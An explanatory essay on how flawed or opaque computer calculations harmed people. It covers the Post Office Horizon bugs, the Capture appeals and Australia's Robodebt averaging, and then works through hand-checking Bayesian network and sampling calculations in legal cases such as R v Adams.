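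A customer who saw a blank for Tuesday would know what to ask about. If she sees only £9, she has to discover that Tuesday's reading is an estimate and then find out how the supplier made it. Looking at the meter will not help, because its reading of 130 is correct.

### How Horizon calculated a shortfall

The Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches in 2000 and moved to an online version in 2010. Fujitsu ran the system for the Post Office under contract. In 2019 Peter Fraser, a High Court judge, ruled on Horizon's reliability in a claim that 555 sub-postmasters had brought against the Post Office.

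As Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, explains, a branch worked in trading periods of four or five weeks. At the start of each period the cash and stock in the branch were supposed to match Horizon's figures. Horizon then recorded every transaction and delivery, and worked out what should be there at the end. For cash, the calculation was:

expected cash = opening cash + recorded receipts − recorded payments

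shortfall = expected cash − counted cash

If Horizon recorded £1,000 that a branch never received, the expected cash rose by £1,000, and a sub-postmaster who counted the money correctly would still be £1,000 short. The arithmetic was simple, and most of the errors came from entries that were wrongly included in the sum or missing from it.

Branch data in the Post Office's Horizon system could be corrected in several ways. A sub-postmaster could reverse an entry made by mistake. After a power cut, Horizon tried to recover the interrupted transactions. The Post Office could send a branch a "transaction correction" to put its accounts right, and staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could change a branch's data remotely.

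### A reversal that doubled the amount

Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) traces how a bug in 2003 turned a transaction into a false discrepancy. The affected branch divided its cash and stock among "stock units", each with its own balance. The sub-postmaster recorded a delivery of £13,910 in unit Y and kept working there when he should have moved to unit I. When he noticed, he used Horizon's reversal function to remove the delivery from Y.

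The balance should have gone from £13,910 to zero. Instead Horizon added the amount a second time, and unit Y showed a discrepancy of £27,820. The sub-postmaster rang the helpline and tried more reversals. These failed, and he saw an error message that the first reversal had completed successfully.

The bug came from an earlier repair, in which programmers had changed the code so that a partial cash settlement would always reduce a running total. The changed code did not account for reversals, so when somebody reversed a cash delivery, it used a plus sign where it needed a minus. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, attributed the bug's release to a failure of regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything else has broken.

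Someone who knew no programming could have found the fault by looking at the two entries side by side, £13,910 and then another £13,910 labelled as a reversal. With only the balance to go on, they would have seen a man who could not account for £27,820. The first explanation was that he had made a mistake, and the Post Office was still partly arguing this at the trial sixteen years later.

This bug probably led to no convictions. According to the Post Office, Fujitsu had a fix in 2,178 branches within 15 days of the first report, and Fraser found no evidence that any branch's accounts stayed wrong. But the sub-postmaster had followed the system's instructions for correcting an error, and doing so made the error worse.

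### Missing, recycled and invisible entries

Some of the largest false figures came from missing data. In November 1999 Horizon failed to read some of the stored transactions when it compiled a summary for the Dungannon branch, and the summary showed a discrepancy of £43,000. A branch in Yate Sodbury had a discrepancy of £52,814.29. Fraser quotes a Fujitsu fault record showing that the system had not been detecting these failures. New York City's DNA program FST also dropped data without telling its users. Horizon's stored transactions were intact, and running the summary again would very likely have given the right figure. But a sub-postmaster who believed the first summary and paid in the difference before closing the period would have lost that money.

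After Fujitsu changed how Horizon archived its records in 2011, entries left over from late 2010 reappeared in some branches' accounts when the same trading period came round again. One branch showed a loss of £9,799.88 and another a gain of £3,100. The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which wrote the sums off but did not ask Fujitsu to find the cause, and the problem recurred the following year.

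Recovery after an interruption is the clearest case of a system filling in its records. Suppose the connection fails during a transaction, and Horizon later writes the recovered version into the next trading period. The branch then shows a loss in the first period and an equal gain in the second, which cancel out. But Horizon sometimes wrote the recovered transaction into an earlier period that the branch had already closed, which left a loss with no matching gain, as the Post Office accepted in its submissions. In a 2011 case involving £195 and a sub-postmaster named Tank, a Fujitsu engineer concluded that the customer's account should be right but that the branch would be short.

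In 2010, a bug in Horizon hid discrepancies from sub-postmasters at about 60 branches. If a sub-postmaster with a discrepancy pressed "cancel" while closing an accounting period, and then closed the period anyway in the same session, the discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts. Horizon gave no explicit message, so the sub-postmaster had no reason to think that the two sets of accounts disagreed.

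The bug named after the Dalmellington branch was also hard to spot, because it looked like a user's mistake. A sub-postmaster there tried to send £8,000 to a small part-time branch that she also ran. The screen stayed open when it should have closed, and each further press of "enter" repeated the transfer, so four presses recorded £32,000. Fujitsu later found 112 possible cases going back to 2010, though nobody had recognised the bug until 2015. The Post Office pointed out at the trial that an outsider could not have told the bug apart from somebody accidentally recording the same cash twice. Fraser thought this helped the sub-postmasters' case, because it meant the bug left no visible sign.

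### How many bugs, and how much they mattered

The two sides' experts drew up a table of 29 alleged bugs. They agreed that there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 of them had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), the judge's list of his findings, keeps all 29 entries but notes that several did not affect branch accounts and that one arose from communication failures outside Horizon, probably in BT's equipment or lines.

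The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, argued that many of the bugs had only a "transient" effect, because somebody later issued a transaction correction. The Dalmellington bug partly supports his argument. People corrected 108 of the 112 possible cases at the time, and Fraser accepted that, on the evidence, no sub-postmaster had ended up paying for the bug. An accounting system with good human checks can tolerate a fair number of software faults.

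Fraser still counted such effects as lasting. The corrections came from outside Horizon and depended on somebody noticing that the accounts were wrong. They show only that people corrected the errors they knew about. If a false shortfall looks just like carelessness or theft, any that nobody corrected will be recorded as carelessness or theft.

### What Fujitsu could change and what sub-postmasters could see

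In the original version of Horizon, branch computers stored transactions as messages and exchanged copies of them with the central system. Fujitsu support staff could add new messages there, and Horizon processed them like any other transactions. Richard Roll, a former member of the team, told the court that staff could insert an entry through the branch's own counter, so that it looked like the sub-postmaster's work. Staff could do something similar in the online version. After the bug that hid discrepancies in 2010, Fujitsu injected the correction directly into one branch's accounts.

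A briefing on the judgment for the Post Office board acknowledged that Fujitsu had wide abilities to edit branch data remotely, and that the judge had found the controls on them "inadequate". The Post Office itself could insert transactions only when its staff were physically in the branch. It had accepted these facts about Fujitsu's access and its own before the trial, after years of publicly denying that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely.

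Remote access has a legitimate use, because support staff have to repair damaged records in thousands of branches and sending an engineer to each one would be slow. The bugs can also be explained without it. It mattered to the prosecutions because they relied on the inference that if the accounts were wrong, someone in the branch must have made them wrong. Once a third party could add entries that looked like the sub-postmaster's own, prosecutors could not safely draw that inference without a reliable log of who had done what.

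A sub-postmaster could see the cash in the safe, Horizon's figure for what should be there, and reports of recent transactions in the branch. Fujitsu had much more information, including fault tickets, a log of known errors, and archived audit data that the Post Office had to request from it, under a contract that let it charge for some requests. Fujitsu's staff knew for years about a fault in transfers of cash between stock units. In February 2006 one of them, Anne Chambers, wrote that it had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told the sub-postmasters about it.

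The Post Office did not usually look for it either. Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and thats what they became* describes a report on the Post Office's investigators by Ron Warmington, a fraud investigator who had earlier examined Horizon at the Post Office's request. Warmington found that the investigators concentrated on getting an admission of false accounting and showed little or no willingness to find the cause of a shortfall. He did not interview them, and worked from his knowledge of the cases. False accounting was often the easier charge because a sub-postmaster who could not pay a false shortfall might sign off accounts she knew to be wrong so that she could open the next morning.

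### The people who paid

Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington whose accounts showed deficits over twelve weeks in 2004. He refused to pay the £27,000 the Post Office demanded and went bankrupt, according to Computer Weekly. Seema Misra told her trial that the computer was responsible but could not show how, and she went to prison while pregnant.

According to the Solicitors Journal, over 700 sub-postmasters were convicted between 2000 and 2015. After the judgment, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, began sending cases back to the appeal courts. The courts had quashed more than 70 convictions by the time Bentham's Gaze published *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*. Progress was so slow that Parliament quashed the rest by legislation in 2024, which it had never done on such a scale.

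Many more people were never prosecuted but lost money because they covered the supposed shortfalls themselves. By June 2025 the government's compensation schemes had paid about £1 billion to more than 7,300 claimants. In July 2025 Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report. He concluded that senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the Post Office kept saying that the system's data were always accurate. He could not rule out that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

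### The disputed Capture appeals

Horizon's predecessor, Capture, ran on a PC in the branch. Narinder Aujla used it in Dudley, and about a year after it was installed he began to see discrepancies he could not explain. He covered the small ones with his own money. When they became too large, the Post Office's helpline told him to roll the losses over to the next week, and the total grew each time he did. In 1996 auditors told him £10,000 was missing. A jury convicted him of theft in 1998, he went to prison, and he later repaid the £10,000 in instalments.

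The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC* announced in late 2026 that Aujla's case would go to the Court of Appeal. The CCRC relied on his own statement and two reports. In one, Kroll, a firm that the government had hired, found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls. The other dates from 1997, before Aujla's trial, when solicitors for another sub-postmaster, Patricia Owen, commissioned a computing consultancy to examine the program. The consultancy identified several faults that users would not necessarily notice.

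The Post Office is contesting the Capture appeals that have reached the court. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, explained in a letter that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on evidence from Capture, and that there seemed to be other evidence against the defendants (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*). The Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, whose members include Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Beamish, replied in June 2026 that this was neither balanced nor persuasive. Its chair, Christopher Hodges, called the Post Office's conflict of interest "blatant". Railton had told a parliamentary committee in January that legislation should overturn the Capture convictions, as it had the Horizon ones.

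Railton's legal point is reasonable. The court has to decide whether each conviction is unsafe, and a conviction may be safe despite a faulty program in the branch, for example if there was independent proof of theft. The Criminal Cases Review Commission has received 40 applications about systems older than Horizon. It has turned down 21 and referred four, and it was still reviewing 12. Hodges also overstated the Commission's position when he wrote that it had found a "clear case", because its test is only whether there is a real possibility that the court will quash the conviction.

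But it is uncomfortable for the Post Office to rely on gaps in the evidence. The part Capture's figures played in a 1990s trial may now be unclear partly because nobody at the time had to record how the program arrived at them. Hodges suggested that the court could arrange independent help if needed, which seems a better way to test the remaining evidence than leaving it to the organisation that brought the prosecutions.

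### Robodebt: the right calculation of the wrong thing

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a correction can do the same kind of damage even when the software has no bug. Australia pays welfare benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office mostly had annual totals. From 2015 the government compared the two by computer, and where it had no fortnightly figures, it often filled them in by dividing the annual income by 26.

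A person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, earning nothing. Their annual income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. The program spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. It therefore wrongly counts 13 × $1,000 = $13,000 of income in the half-year on benefits.

To see how this becomes a debt, suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rates were different and more complicated.) An income of $1,000 would reduce the benefit by half of $900, or $450. Over 13 fortnights the government would demand 13 × $450 = $5,850 from someone who had reported everything honestly and received the right amount.

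Like the electricity supplier's estimate, averaging keeps the total but uses a guess for how it was spread. The guess does no harm if the person earned the same amount all year. It also gives the right total for someone on benefit all year whose earnings always stayed in the range where the 50-cent rule applies. Outside these cases it can err in either direction. Someone on benefit all year who earned $200 in half the fortnights and nothing in the rest was overpaid by 13 × $50 = $650, but their average is $100, so the program would calculate no debt.

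An audit of the code would have found that it divided by 26, as specified, so the scheme could pass verification and still fail validation. Testing the scheme on a few hundred cases with known payslips would have quickly exposed the problem.

The government asked people to explain the mismatch before setting a debt. If they did not respond, or could not produce payslips that were sometimes years old, it generally used the average. Officers had previously done more of this checking themselves, such as by getting information from employers. The scheme moved that work to recipients, who in effect had to disprove a figure the government had only estimated.

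The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found the scheme neither fair nor legal, and made 57 recommendations. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow the government to base debts on averaging in this way. The scheme still ran until late 2019. It was meant to save money, but the commission found that it cost more than it saved. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands were among the witnesses.

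When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it had already stated that the government unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. The government agreed to pay $112 million on top of refunds, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million.

### The record that a correction should leave

To check the result, the sub-postmaster with the doubled delivery or the worker with the averaged income would have had to repeat the system's correction. That requires at least the original, unaltered data and the rule the system applied, including the software version, because only some releases had the reversal bug.

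The third item is who or what applied the rule, and when. A change that Fujitsu made from its own offices raises different questions from one the sub-postmaster made at the counter. The date lets someone compare the correction with the operator's log of known faults.

The fourth item is the result with and without the correction. This is the quickest to read because it shows whether the correction matters. Few people will dispute a bill that is £9 with the estimate and £9.02 without it, but a debt that is $5,850 with averaging and nothing without it depends entirely on the averaging.

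Finally, the person affected needs notice, since people don't ask for records they don't know exist. The notice has to state that the figure is an estimate or a correction, which a bare demand for payment does not do.

| The record should contain | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Fujitsu archived it, but sub-postmasters could not get the full data themselves | The government had annual income; the fortnightly figures were in payslips that recipients had to find |
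| The rule applied | Fujitsu's fault tickets described many of the errors, but branches did not see them | Division by 26, which anyone could follow but which the letters did not clearly explain |
| Who or what applied it, and when | Unreliable for remote changes, because the controls were inadequate | Clear enough: the government's program, when it calculated the debt |
| The result with and without it | Not shown to the branch | Not shown; without averaging, many of the debts had no basis |
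| Notice to the person affected | Often none, as when discrepancies vanished from the screen | A letter about a mismatch, which some people never received and which did not make the estimate plain |

Horizon did badly on every criterion. Robodebt did better on some, and one extra sentence in each of its letters could have made a large difference: "We do not know what you earned in these fortnights, so we have assumed $1,000 in each." Most people who had been out of work would have seen the error. They might still not have got anyone to listen, and the sentence would not have made the debts lawful.

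A complete record can also preserve a mistake. When the old entries reappeared in branch accounts in 2011, Horizon prompted sub-postmasters to clear the wrong amount, and its audit trail recorded that they had done so. Fraser quotes a note by Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, which explains how to find the right figure by taking the balances from the previous period's statement and adding every transaction since. This works only if the operator keeps the earlier statement, so the original data must go back to a point before the fault.

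Not every correction needs a letter. Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day, and a scale that averages its readings may make several corrections a second. For routine filtering, it should be enough to publish the rule and keep some of the raw readings for testing. A full record is justified where a correction changes what somebody owes or is used to accuse them. Keeping one is usually practical, since operators need to store extra entries only for the figures they change.

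## Checking a probabilistic calculation by hand

The Robodebt calculation was easy to repeat because it mostly meant dividing by 26. Some probabilities from Bayesian networks can also be checked by hand. The five-variable network that Fenton and Neil thought difficult to work through by hand takes only 32 multiplications, 7 additions and 1 division. Other networks range from easy to infeasible, and the number of variables is a poor guide to how hard the calculation will be.

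### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H), the prior probability, is how likely the hypothesis was before the evidence. The numerator is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence turns up. The denominator adds to this the probability that the evidence turns up although the hypothesis is false.

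Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, imagine a crime on an island where Fred lives with 1,000 other people. DNA from the scene gives a partial profile that 1 person in 100 has, and Fred has it. Before the test, the probability that the DNA came from somebody else was 1,000/1,001. If it did, Fred had a 1 in 100 chance of matching anyway, and if it was his, he was certain to match. The theorem then gives

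(1/100 × 1,000/1,001) ÷ (1/100 × 1,000/1,001 + 1 × 1/1,001) = 10/11,

so there is a 91% chance that the DNA is not Fred's. A simple count confirms this, because about 10 of the other islanders should have the same profile and Fred is one of 11.

The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Fred's odds before the evidence were 1 to 1,000 and the likelihood ratio is 100, so his odds after it are 1 to 10.

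A person can combine two pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the pieces are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In Fenton and Neil's example, the DNA match against Fred has a ratio of 100 and an eyewitness's evidence has a ratio of 5, which gives a combined ratio of 500. If the witness had heard about the DNA match before she spoke, she would have been more likely to identify Fred whether or not he was there. In their example, her ratio then falls to 3 and the combined ratio to 300. A Bayesian network accounts for such dependencies.

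### Eight products

The arrows in a Bayesian network run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, states that the probability of any complete combination of values is the product of the matching entry from each table. To find the probability of guilt, a person lists every complete combination that agrees with the evidence, multiplies the entries for each, and divides the sum for the combinations that include guilt by the sum for all those listed.

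The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives a three-variable example that can be checked by hand in a few steps. A suspect has a 1% prior probability of being the murderer. His blood type matches a stain, which is certain if he is guilty and has a probability of 6.3% if he isn't. A witness saw him nearby, which has a probability of 70% if he is guilty and 40% if he isn't. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.007 for guilt and 0.99 × 0.063 × 0.4 = 0.0249 for innocence. Dividing 0.007 by the sum of the two gives a 0.219 probability of guilt, which matches the software's answer. The entry calls hand calculation "cumbersome" even for an example this small, but that seems too pessimistic, since the check takes four multiplications, an addition and a division.

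The network in Fenton and Neil describes a serious crime in a city of 10,000 people. Guilt influences whether a person has a previous similar conviction and whether there is hard evidence against them. These two variables influence whether the person is charged and tried, and the charge and the hard evidence influence the verdict.

| Probability of | Value |
|---|---|
| Being guilty | 0.0001 |
| A previous similar conviction | 0.1 if guilty, 0.0001 if innocent |
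| Hard evidence | 0.95 if guilty, 0.000001 if innocent |
| A charge, with hard evidence | 0.9999 with a previous conviction, 0.99 without |
| A charge, with no hard evidence | 0.02 with a previous conviction, 0.00001 without |
| An acquittal after a charge | 0.01 with hard evidence, 0.99 without |

Suppose a jury has acquitted someone. The charge and the verdict are known, which leaves three unknown yes/no variables and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each combination gives a product of five factors, in the order of the table above: guilt or innocence, previous conviction, hard evidence, charge and acquittal.

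| Guilty | Previous conviction | Hard evidence | Factors | Product (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.9999 × 0.01 | 0.0950 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.01 | 0.8465 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.00001 × 0.99 | below 0.0001 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.9999 × 0.0001 × 0.000001 × 0.9999 × 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
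| No | Yes | No | 0.9999 × 0.0001 × 0.999999 × 0.02 × 0.99 | 1.9798 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.000001 × 0.99 × 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| No | No | No | 0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.999999 × 0.00001 × 0.99 | 9.8980 |

The products for guilt add up to 0.9514 and those for innocence to 11.8877, so the probability of guilt is 0.9514 ÷ 12.8391 = 0.0741. If a previous conviction is then discovered, only the four combinations with a previous conviction remain. Their products add up to 0.1049 for guilt and 2.0847 overall, which gives a probability of 0.0503. For a person who has been charged but not yet acquitted, the last factor drops out of every product. The total for guilt is then 94.1541 and the overall total 107.1418, which gives 0.8788.

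Fenton and Neil report the same three figures from the Hugin software, to four decimal places. The products also reproduce a result that Fenton and Neil mention in passing, the fall in the probability of hard evidence from 0.0741 to 0.0456 when the old conviction becomes known. This is strong evidence that Hugin calculated these results correctly, because the hand calculation used none of its code. It is only weak evidence of how Hugin performs on a network of 500 variables.

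Checking by hand also catches errors in copying figures from the screen to the page. In the appendix to their 2000 paper, Fenton and Neil double the chance that a guilty person has an earlier conviction and give the probability of guilt as 0.09. The hand calculation gives 0.0958, which rounds to 0.10, so they may have cut off the last digits. In the 2021 paper, they divide a 0.052% probability of guilt by a 99.48% probability of innocence. The two should add up to 100%, so someone evidently dropped a 9 from 99.948%. Neither error affects the argument.

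### How the work grows

Each additional unknown yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations, so 30 variables give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. A person working out one product a minute, without rest, would need about 2,040 years to finish.

In the jury network, many products share factors, so a person who adds up the possibilities for the previous conviction first can reuse the results. This cuts the multiplications from 32 to 18. The general method, called variable elimination, removes one unknown at a time by adding over its values and keeps only a small table of the results that later steps need.

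This can save a great deal of work. Suppose 30 office workers copy a yes/no answer in turn, each from the one before, and each has a 1% chance of writing down the opposite. The first copy is right with probability 0.99. The second is right if both workers copied correctly or both made a mistake, so its probability of being right is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802. Applying the same rule to 0.9802 gives 0.9706 for the third copy, and so on to 0.7727 for the thirtieth. Each step requires only the probability that the previous copy is right, not knowledge of which workers made mistakes. The full calculation takes 58 multiplications, 29 additions and 29 subtractions, which can be done by hand in an afternoon. Gao (2012) notes in *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* that for any network with the structure of a tree, which includes chains,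 the effort grows only in proportion to the network's size.

Networks with many cross-connections are harder to check by hand. An example is a wall of 900 tiles, 30 across and 30 down, where the chance that a tile is damp depends on the tile above it and the tile to its left. Each tile's own table is tiny, but a person working down the wall must keep track of how the 30 tiles along the current edge vary together, because they all affect what comes next. A table for 30 tiles has 2³⁰ entries, which is again about a billion.

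Mathematicians measure this kind of entanglement by treewidth. They divide the network's variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Each variable must appear in some group together with all its direct influences, and the groups containing any one variable must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) gives the formal definition and uses variable elimination as an efficient method when treewidth is bounded. A chain has a treewidth of 1, the jury network 2, and the damp wall about 30. With yes/no variables, the largest table has roughly 2^(treewidth + 1) entries.

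*Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) reports that all known exact methods have running times exponential in treewidth, and *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) adds that this dependence may well be unavoidable. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) found that even for networks of the most favourable shape, no algorithm's running time grows only as a fixed power of the treewidth, given a standard assumption about which problems are hard.

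### What the hardness results mean

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof turns a puzzle into a network. Suppose a machine has 30 switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 4 is on or switch 9 is off", and the puzzle is whether any setting of the switches satisfies all of them. In the network, each switch has an even chance of being on, other variables test the conditions, and a last variable is true if every test succeeds. The probability that the last variable is true is the number of successful settings divided by 2³⁰, so if it is above zero, the puzzle has a solution.

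The problem is probably even harder than Cooper's result suggests, because in the same construction, multiplying the exact probability by 2³⁰ gives the number of settings that work, and counting solutions seems to be much harder than finding one. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, therefore classify the problem as #P-hard, the computer science term for hard counting problems. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that counting stays intractable even for very restricted kinds of conditions, and that for most of these even approximating the count is intractable. He also found some restricted kinds for which counting is easy.

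Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the answer, which would satisfy most users, is NP-hard. Huggins explains the two kinds of error they considered. If the true probability is 0.0503 and the tolerance is 0.01, an absolute approximation may lie anywhere from 0.0403 to 0.0603, while a relative one must lie within about 1% of the true value, from 0.0498 to 0.0508. No fast method achieves either kind of approximation for every network, and random sampling does not help unless most computer scientists are wrong about a related question. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* reaches a similar conclusion about several looser guarantees used in practice.

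All of these results concern the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network may still be easy. A lawyer who hears that nobody can check a calculation because it is NP-hard should ask for the network's treewidth. The results give a reason to doubt a vendor who promises quick and accurate answers for every possible network, but they don't imply that a program's answers are wrong.

The negative result on approximation also depends on extreme probabilities. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that it holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. For networks without them, they found a randomized method that quickly gives a good relative approximation. Huggins describes the condition as a limit on how many times more probable any value can be in one circumstance than in another. This ratio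 is very high in the jury network, where hard evidence is 950,000 times more probable against a guilty person than against an innocent one, but the calculation is still easy because the network is small.

### Estimating by random sampling

When exact calculation takes too much computation, a program can estimate the answer by random sampling. The simplest way to do this for the jury network is to simulate people, drawing guilt or innocence with the probabilities in the table, then a criminal record, and so on along the arrows. The program keeps the people who were charged and acquitted and counts how many of them were guilty. But only about 1 simulated person in 78,000 is charged and acquitted, so 10,000 useful cases would require almost 780 million people. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, identify probabilities close to zero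 as a particular problem for such simulations.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this waste by moving at random only among combinations that agree with the evidence. For the acquitted person, these are the eight in the table of products. In a common version, the program starts at any combination, picks one of the three unknown variables at random, and compares the current product with the product after switching that variable. If the new product is larger, the program makes the switch. If it is smaller, the program divides it by the old one, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and switches only if the number is below that ratio. Otherwise it stays and counts the same combination again. In the long run, the share of steps it spends at combinations in which the person is guilty approaches 0.0741.

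Suppose the program is at the most probable combination: innocent, no previous conviction, no hard evidence. The proposed move is to add a previous conviction. The ratio is 1.9798 ÷ 9.8980 = 0.2, so the program would move if the random number were 0.13 and stay if it were 0.65. Anyone with the table and a list of random numbers could follow the calculation step by step.

The method can handle a billion combinations because it needs only the ratio of two products, not the total over all combinations. But it may take a long time to give a good answer. To get from the most probable innocent combination to the most probable guilty one, the program has to pass through an improbable one, and it usually rejects that step. On average it needs about 3,700 steps to reach the main guilty combinations. A run of 1,000 steps that began with an innocent combination would usually put the probability of guilt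 at or near zero.

A hand check of such an estimate can mean one of two things, the first of which is repeating the calculation exactly. A computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same program with the same seed, data and settings should produce the same result to the last digit. If the result differs, something has changed. Repetition is a good test of whether the record is complete, but it also repeats any mistake in the code.

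The other is agreement within sampling error, which is the only option for someone who writes a separate program. For independent draws, the typical error is the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the true probability and n is the number of draws. With p = 0.0741 and 10,000 draws, the error is 0.0026. Two such estimates of 0.071 and 0.077 are compatible, but 0.071 and 0.090 are not. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

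Steps in a Markov chain are not independent, because each one starts where the last one ended. In the jury network, 100,000 steps give only about as much information as 180 independent draws, and the typical error is 0.019. A correctly executed run could therefore give 0.05 or 0.10. Two short runs that both start with an innocent combination may also give almost the same misleading estimate, near zero. It is safer to start the runs from very different combinations and check whether their estimates converge.

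Some probabilistic genotyping software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to work out which people's DNA could have produced a mixture. Nobody could repeat a whole run by hand. Suppose a laboratory runs eight chains of 100,000 steps each, and a person needs ten minutes per step. The 800,000 steps would take over 133,000 hours, or about 78 working years. Ten minutes is probably too little, because a step can involve predicting the measurements at many places in the DNA. A person could still check a few recorded steps, or use one of the quicker tests that do not repeat the calculation.

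### *R v Adams*

In *R v Adams*, an English rape trial, a defence expert explained Bayes' theorem to the jury. The prosecution's main evidence was a DNA match. The prosecution put the probability that an unrelated man would match by chance at 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued that 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million might be more appropriate (Aitken and Taroni, *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, 2008). The victim had not picked Adams out at an identity parade, and her description of her attacker did not fit him well. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi.

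The defence invited the jurors to put a number on everything. For illustration, the failed identification had a probability of 0.1 if Adams was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent, so it counted 9 to 1 in his favour. The alibi had probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, which made it 2 to 1 in his favour. The odds before any of this evidence were 200,000 to 1 against guilt. With the defence's middle figure for the DNA, the calculation is

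(1 ÷ 200,000) × 20,000,000 ÷ 9 ÷ 2 = 5.6,

or odds of 5.6 to 1 that Adams was guilty, a probability of 85%. With the prosecution's figure of 1 in 200 million it would be 98%, and with 1 in 2 million only 36%.

The jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal and ordered a retrial, but objected that the method intruded on the jury's task of weighing the evidence with common sense and knowledge of the world. At the retrial the defence again explained the Bayesian approach, and the second jury also convicted. This time the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. It called evidence of this kind "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment" and doubted that jurors would fully understand or accurately apply the method. It held that in cases like this one, experts should not encourage juries to attach numbers to non-scientific evidence. Experts could still give the statistics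 of the DNA match itself.

Fenton and Neil wanted software to do the sums because they believed that much of the confusion in such cases came from the calculations, not the assumptions behind them. That is plausible for a network with dependencies. It is less convincing for *Adams*, where, as they acknowledged in 2021, the defence simply multiplied the likelihood ratios of three pieces of evidence, which could be done on a pocket calculator. No software can determine whether a failed identification should count 9 to 1 in the defendant's favour, which was the difficult question for a juror.

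They also proposed to keep the probability tables away from lay people such as jurors, and to let others settle them separately. This would simplify the presentation, but in *Adams* the disputed DNA figure alone moved the result between 36% and 98%, and a juror who saw only the result would not know how much it depended on that figure.

### When the arithmetic is right and the inputs are not

Ronald Meester, a mathematician who works on forensic cases, thinks the inputs are the real problem. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester (2019) comments on two analyses of the Simonshaven case, a Dutch killing in which the rival explanation was that a man in the bushes was the killer. Christian Dahlman had multiplied likelihood ratios, and Fenton and colleagues had built a Bayesian network. Dahlman estimated that one bundle of evidence was five times more likely if the defendant was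 guilty. "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" Meester asks. When an analyst multiplies many such numbers, the differences between the values they could have chosen multiply too.

He objects that two teams working independently on the same case would certainly produce very different networks, as Dahlman and Fenton's team did. Sensitivity analysis would not reveal this, because it tests how small changes to the numbers in one network affect the result and does not compare that network with another team's. He also reports that Dutch courts had dismissed Bayesian reports on whole cases at least five times in the preceding years. In one of those judgments, the court warned that numbers create an impression of objectivity.

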